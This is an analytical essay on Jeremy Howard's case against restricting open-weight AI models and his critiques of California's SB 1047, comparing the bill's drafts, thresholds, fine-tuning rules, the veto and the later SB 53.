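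In a 2016 email that Willison (2024) quoted, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever argued that if AI suddenly began to improve very quickly, and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware" to build the unsafe one. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten had also objected to OpenAI's early plans for openness, but now thinks the problem is smaller. In 2016 he assumed that anyone with the algorithm could run a frontier lab. Now people who download a model can use it but can't readily improve on the frontier, because training takes so much computing power.

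He also estimates that the best open-weight models are about six months behind the best closed ones. If companies learn to control their own systems, he reasons, they will have those six months to prepare for uncontrolled open versions. That reassures only people who expect the companies to succeed, and he says nobody yet knows how to align AI. The programmer antirez also thinks AI might cause human extinction, but he sees the danger in a few chief executives making hard choices for humanity without the background or legitimacy to do so. Howard would probably agree. But a few executives also choose for everybody when they release weights, and voters can't reverse that choice later.

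### The essay's forecasts and the events of 2026

Howard wrote "We have time" and cited a 114-page analysis by Ted Sanders of OpenAI and Ari Allyn-Feuer of the drug company GSK. They put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1 percent. In December 2023, as Willison recorded, Howard said that current language models were "not a path to ASI" (artificial superintelligence) because they failed at problems that required planning and backtracking.

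The 2043 estimate can't be fully tested yet, and it uses a demanding definition of AI that could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. But a figure below 1 percent now looks badly overconfident. The *System Card* thread lists scores of 97.6 percent for Mythos Preview and 42.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, on problems from the 2026 US mathematical olympiad. Staff who used Mythos estimated that it made them about four times as productive as they were without AI. That supports step 2 of Howard's argument, though Anthropic did not think the model was close to replacing its research scientists.

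The short timeline weakens his call for patience more than his warning about power. The estimate never fitted that warning very well, because if transformative AI was that unlikely before 2043, so was the future in which licensing would be disastrous.

Open models have done better than Howard feared. In 2023 he ranked the best of them with the cheaper commercial models, below GPT-4, and warned that the EU's AI Act might effectively ban them, which it did not do. Astral Codex Ten reports that China makes the best open models and that open models have stayed about six months behind the leading models for several years, though the six-month figure is one blogger's estimate. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) saw signs in July that the gap was closing. A six-month lead still matters if the leading model can break into most software, but it doesn't permanently divide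 people into haves and have-nots.

Big companies have not taken the positions the essay would suggest, either. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of others signed a letter supporting open weights, and Google and OpenAI joined them within days. Anthropic did not sign. Axios pointed out that a company's position tends to follow its business model; Nvidia, for example, sells more chips when there are more models. Artzi complained that self-interest on every side was keeping the debate shallow.

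The restriction of Mythos fits the essay much better. Anthropic kept its strongest model, chose who could use it, and later offered everyone else a guarded version called Fable. nlh, a user in the Mythos thread, wrote of "haves" and "have-nots", terms Howard also uses. But no licensing law had forced Anthropic to do this. Fable also came out only two months after Mythos Preview, as Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* notes. Companies can create the gap in step 2 without help from regulators, so blocking laws like those FAR proposed would not close it.

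On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but an October 2026 article in Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice. This came close to what Howard had warned about, with officials deciding who may have the most powerful technology. He had also expected AI companies to gain the upper hand over the governments that tried to regulate them, but Anthropic complied when the government made it withdraw its models.

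Konwinski (2026) has since made a similar argument to the essay's in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. Konwinski accepts that advanced AI might enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but still objects to a handful of companies deciding who can work at the frontier. A user resubmitted the essay to Hacker News around 10 June, and a saved copy of that submission shows one point and no comments.

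## How Howard read California's SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024 to prevent catastrophes that very large future AI models might cause or make possible. Howard wrote about it three times. On 29 April he called its definition of a covered model too broad. On 17 June he argued that the bill covered almost nothing, and on 19 June he explained how he thought the drafting error happened. Legislators amended the bill ten times before passing it, so some of his claims fit only some drafts.

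### What the bill required

The main duties applied to whoever trained a covered model. Before training, a developer had to protect the weights from theft, be able to shut the model down, and write a safety protocol that included tests. Before using the model or making it available, the developer had to assess whether it could enable a "critical harm", defined as a weapon causing mass casualties, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure doing at least $500 million of damage, similar damage by a model acting on its own, or comparably serious harm. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. In the spring drafts, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation.

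Every draft of SB 1047 used a training threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) quoted Wiener's estimate that the largest models so far had used about a tenth of that.

The rest of the definition kept changing. When Howard made his submission, the current text was the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as amended on 16 April. By the time of his June article, the Legislature had published the 5 June version. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed further changes for a hearing on 18 June. The final text is in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, under the title *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

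| Draft | Covered model | When a fine-tuned copy counts as a new model | Standard of safety | Copies the developer must be able to shut down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance to a 2024 model of that size | Never | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, to be exempt | All those in the possession or control "of a person" |
| 5 June | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing | Above 25% of the original computation | "Reasonable assurance", which need not be certainty | Those held by the original developer or a computing-cluster operator, with an exception for open licences |
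| 18 June proposal | As on 5 June | From 3×10^25 operations | Reasonable assurance | Modified or unmodified copies the developer controls |
| Final | As on 5 June | From 3×10^25 operations, if they cost over $10 million | Reasonable care | Those the developer controls |

### The April submission

In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, Howard told the bill's authors that the definition of a covered model was "extremely broad" and might cover many open models that posed little risk. He compared a model to a word processor or a web browser, and argued that if developers of such tools were liable for misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could afford to make them. He asked legislators to regulate the use of AI in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. He also thought the bill would make AI less safe, because fewer outsiders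 could look for problems and a few large companies would become single points of failure.

No open model came near 10^26 operations in April 2024, so the complaint about breadth depends on the second half of the definition, the performance test. That test compared later models with a fixed standard from 2024. Suppose better methods halved the computation needed for a given performance every year. After three years, a model could reach the 2024 standard with

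$$\frac{10^{26}}{2^3} = 1.25\times10^{25}$$

operations, and the bill would cover it. After ten years the figure would be about 10^23. The definition would therefore have reached cheaper and cheaper models, including many that were no longer remarkable by the standards of their day. The Senate committee, which supported the aim of the bill, also found the test unclear, because nobody had settled who would choose the benchmarks.

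The submission's warning that the bill might "criminalize" well-meaning developers is less convincing, because the penalties for breaking the safety rules were civil. The bill did extend the crime of perjury, since developers had to certify some things under oath, but a developer who made an honest mistake about a model's exemption could report it and stop running the model.

Legislators removed the performance test in the 5 June text and added the $100 million minimum, which addressed much of Howard's complaint. There is no evidence that his submission prompted the changes. An industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had already criticised the definition before the Senate hearing on 2 April.

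### The argument that the bill covered almost nothing

By 17 June Howard had found a different problem. The bill defined an "artificial intelligence model" as a machine-based system that works out from its input "how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments". Howard argued that a base model doesn't meet this definition, because it only predicts missing words. A chat model built on it might, but fine-tuning takes too little computation to reach the bill's computation threshold by itself. As he read it, the bill would therefore cover hardly any large models.

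No court ruled on Howard's reading, but one would probably have rejected it. The definition refers to outputs that *can* influence an environment, and a base model's text can do that as soon as somebody reads it or feeds it to another program. Other parts of the 5 June text also imply that a model exists before anyone adapts it or builds a product around it. They define fine-tuning as further adjustment of an AI model's weights after "its initial training", and they treat a model combined with other software as derived from the model.

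Howard's own figures also weaken his reading. If more than 99 percent of the computation goes into the base model, a threshold of 10^26 operations makes sense only if the law covers base models. Courts are reluctant to read a law in a way that leaves it without effect. It is also unclear whether a chat model's total should exclude the computation used to produce its starting weights.

Still, Howard had found a flaw. A company facing a penalty of $10 million or more would have had good reason to try his argument in court, and legislators should not have given it the chance.

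His two readings are hard to reconcile. Part of the difference comes from changes to the bill, which no longer included the performance test by June. But the 16 April text already contained the words about influencing environments. If those words excluded base models in June, they also excluded them in April, and the definition could not have been extremely broad. Howard seems to have noticed the problem only when he studied the bill more closely.

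Howard's June argument works better as a dilemma. Either the definition leaves out base models and the bill achieves nothing, or it includes them and developers can't release large open models. The second possibility doesn't depend on the doubtful reading of the definition, and it is the one that matters for the rest of his case.

### AB 2885 and the word "system"

Two days later Howard reported that the Assembly's privacy committee had told him the definition came from AB 2885, a bill meant to give California's laws one consistent definition of artificial intelligence. The committee sent him a document showing the American and international definitions behind the wording. They all described a system, but SB 1047 had applied the same words to a model.

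The Senate committee's analysis, written more than two months earlier, supports him on the main point. It lists definitions from a California privacy agency, federal law, the US standards institute NIST, the OECD and the EU's AI Act, all of which describe a machine-based system. The committee combined them into a definition of "artificial intelligence", and the 16 April bill then used that definition for "artificial intelligence model". The March draft had also applied a definition of AI to models, in wording very close to the EU's.

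The history may be more complicated than Howard was told. The Senate committee's wording differs slightly from what he quotes from AB 2885, so the two bills may have drawn on shared work rather than one copying the other. One of the five definitions also weakens his conclusion about base models, because the California privacy agency's draft expressly listed large language models as a kind of artificial intelligence. A definition that refers to "systems" therefore does not necessarily distinguish models from systems the way Howard does.

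Howard proposed to fix this by replacing "model" with "system" throughout the bill. A system would be covered if its models, counting all fine-tuning and merging, had used more computation than the threshold. The duties would then apply to deployment rather than release. He warned against instead deleting the words about influencing environments, because that would clearly bring base models under the bill, and he thought no developer of a large open model could then comply.

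Howard's version would have moved the burden toward small businesses. Suppose Meta spent $200 million training an open-weight model and a start-up of five people built a tutoring service on it. Under the bill, Meta had to do the safety testing, and the June draft expressly excluded application developers who used somebody else's model. Under Howard's definition, the start-up would be running a covered system, because the total would include the computation Meta used to train the model. In April he had worried that small businesses could not afford to comply. To protect them, he would have needed another test, such as the risk of the particular use, which his April submission had recommended.

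Howard admitted that his change would prevent accidents but not deliberate harm. That would still be valuable for many AI harms, such as those caused by a careless welfare algorithm. But SB 1047 was mainly about harm from weapons and attacks on infrastructure, which people rarely cause by accident. His change would have suited the third harm on the bill's list, a model acting on its own, much better than the first two.

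Legislators took neither route. The final text kept the words about influencing environments but used them to define "artificial intelligence", and it didn't separately define "artificial intelligence model". A court would have given "model" its ordinary meaning, making it even harder to argue that a base model isn't a model. The Assembly committee's summary for the 18 June hearing already defined the shorter term. Howard had published his article only the day before the hearing, and nothing indicates that it prompted the change.

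### Who answers for a fine-tuned copy

Howard was on firmer ground about fine-tuning. Under the 5 June text, the original developer stopped being responsible for a copy only if somebody else had fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the original computation. The people who turned Qwen 2 into Dolphin had used about 0.03 percent, and

$$\frac{25\%}{0.03\%} \approx 833$$

so they were more than 800 times below the line. A developer whose model had only just crossed the 10^26 threshold would remain responsible for a copy after 3×10^22 operations of fine-tuning, and for every other copy up to 2.5×10^25.

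Qwen 2 was too small for the bill to cover, and its answers about Taiwan have nothing to do with critical harms. Howard writes that its developers would be "considered responsible for the new behavior", which makes the liability sound broader than it was. The example does show how little work it takes to change a model that someone else is responsible for.

The Assembly committee had the same worry and put it more starkly. According to leaked specifications, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI told customers that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is 65 million times fewer than GPT-4 was trained on. The committee wrote that it was "not clear" a developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a range of fine-tuning. But its amendment did little to address this. It replaced the 25 percent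 rule with a fixed cutoff of 3×10^25 operations, which is slightly more than 25 percent for a model at the threshold, and let a state body revise the number from 2027.

The final text added a minimum cost. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a "covered model derivative" if the fine-tuning used fewer than 3×10^25 operations and cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, this definition excludes, apparently by accident, the cheap fine-tuning Howard was worried about. The omission would not have helped developers much, because another clause required their tests to assess the risks of later modifications, including fine-tuning.

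### Supporters' replies

Supporters said the bill would leave open-source developers almost entirely alone. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page on a website supporting the bill, described covered models as costing over $100 million to train and being substantially more powerful than any in existence. In Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, the blogger Scott Alexander rejected the claim, common on Twitter, that the bill would ban open-source AI. He concluded from Zvi Mowshowitz's analysis that the bill was "actually a pretty good bill".

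Both were describing Senate drafts of the bill, in which $100 million was only an estimate and not yet a required minimum. The website itself mentions "other models with similar capabilities", which is the performance test. Supporters were right about the models of 2024, but at that stage the text did not guarantee the same for later ones. After 5 June the bill protected small developers much better, because it covered a newly trained model only if the computing power used to train it cost more than $100 million. The final text also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, but only if the fine-tuning took at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

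Critics answered that big developers' models, on which everyone else depended, would soon meet the bill's threshold. Tech Policy Press' *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* argued that harmless models might soon be impossible to release openly under the bill, leaving the United States reliant on a handful of companies that charge for access. According to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, Wiener told a sceptical audience at Y Combinator, "I support open source." But critics worried that companies like Meta would stop releasing weights that start-ups could not afford to produce themselves, a concern the cost minimum does not address.

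Whether the reply about shutdowns holds also depends on the draft. The April text referred to copies in the control "of a person", which a nervous developer could take to mean anyone who had downloaded the model. The June texts limited the shutdown duty, and the Assembly committee assured open-source users that their downloads would not contain "an immutable kill switch". Howard's complaint about mandatory shutdowns was reasonable in April but mostly out of date by the summer.

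Supporters also pointed out that the bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee. That standard comes from the final text, which Howard had not seen in June. But the 5 June text already stated that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Twelve days later, Howard still wrote that developers would have to ensure their models could not cause harm, and concluded that they could not release them at all. That doesn't follow from the bill's standard. A developer could have hired experts to fine-tune the model for dangerous purposes, found that it still gave little help with weapons or major cyberattacks, and released it. If the experts had succeeded in making it dangerous, the bill would probably have blocked the release, as intended.

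The part of Howard's objection that remains is the uncertainty developers would have faced. A developer would have had to decide how much testing was reasonable, knowing that it could not recall the weights and that a court might judge the decision after a disaster. Some companies might have kept safe models closed to avoid the risk, but no one knows how many.

### The veto and SB 53

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August 2024 and the Senate on 29 August, according to the California Legislature. Wikipedia's article on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives the votes as 48 to 16 and 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

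Howard's opposition appears in his essays, not in jph00's comments, but other Hacker News users brought him up when they discussed the veto. One called his open letter the best-argued case against the bill. Another quoted its line about a wide range of low-risk open models and asked which open models costing over $100 million he had in mind, and which small businesses would be training them. The bill had no $100 million minimum when Howard wrote that line, but the question is still a good one, because a model that used 10^26 operations would have cost about that much anyway, and Howard named no model that the April text would have covered. Most small businesses stood to lose as users of big open models, not as developers.

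A third user argued that the bill effectively required developers to keep weights secret, because its list of "safety incidents" included theft, inadvertent release and unauthorised use. This overstates the bill's effect. Publishing weights on purpose is not inadvertent release, and an incident counted only if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Even then, the incident triggered a duty to report it, not a ban.

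In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also criticised it for ignoring whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting. Howard had made a similar point about deployment, but so had many other opponents, and there is no evidence that Newsom relied on him. Howard feared that the bill would restrict too many open models, whereas Newsom's first objection implies that a better law might cover more models.

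Howard predicted that restricting Californian releases would make Americans depend more on Chinese models. The bill did not become law, and by 2026 the best open models were Chinese anyway, so the prediction can't be tested.

Wiener introduced another bill, SB 53, in 2025, and Newsom signed it that September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called it much narrower than SB 1047. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a short report on each one. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and summarise the results. The law sets no specific safety standard, and the maximum penalty is $1 million.

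SB 53 again defines an "artificial intelligence model" as a machine-based system, in the wording Howard quoted from AB 2885. But it also defines a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. That describes a base model very well, so his argument from June 2024 would be hard to repeat. The law's definition of "deploy" also covers giving outsiders a model they can change or copy, which Howard calls release and had wanted the law to leave unregulated. A company that publishes its weights in California must now explain what it has done about the risks, but it doesn't have to show that nobody can misuse the weights.
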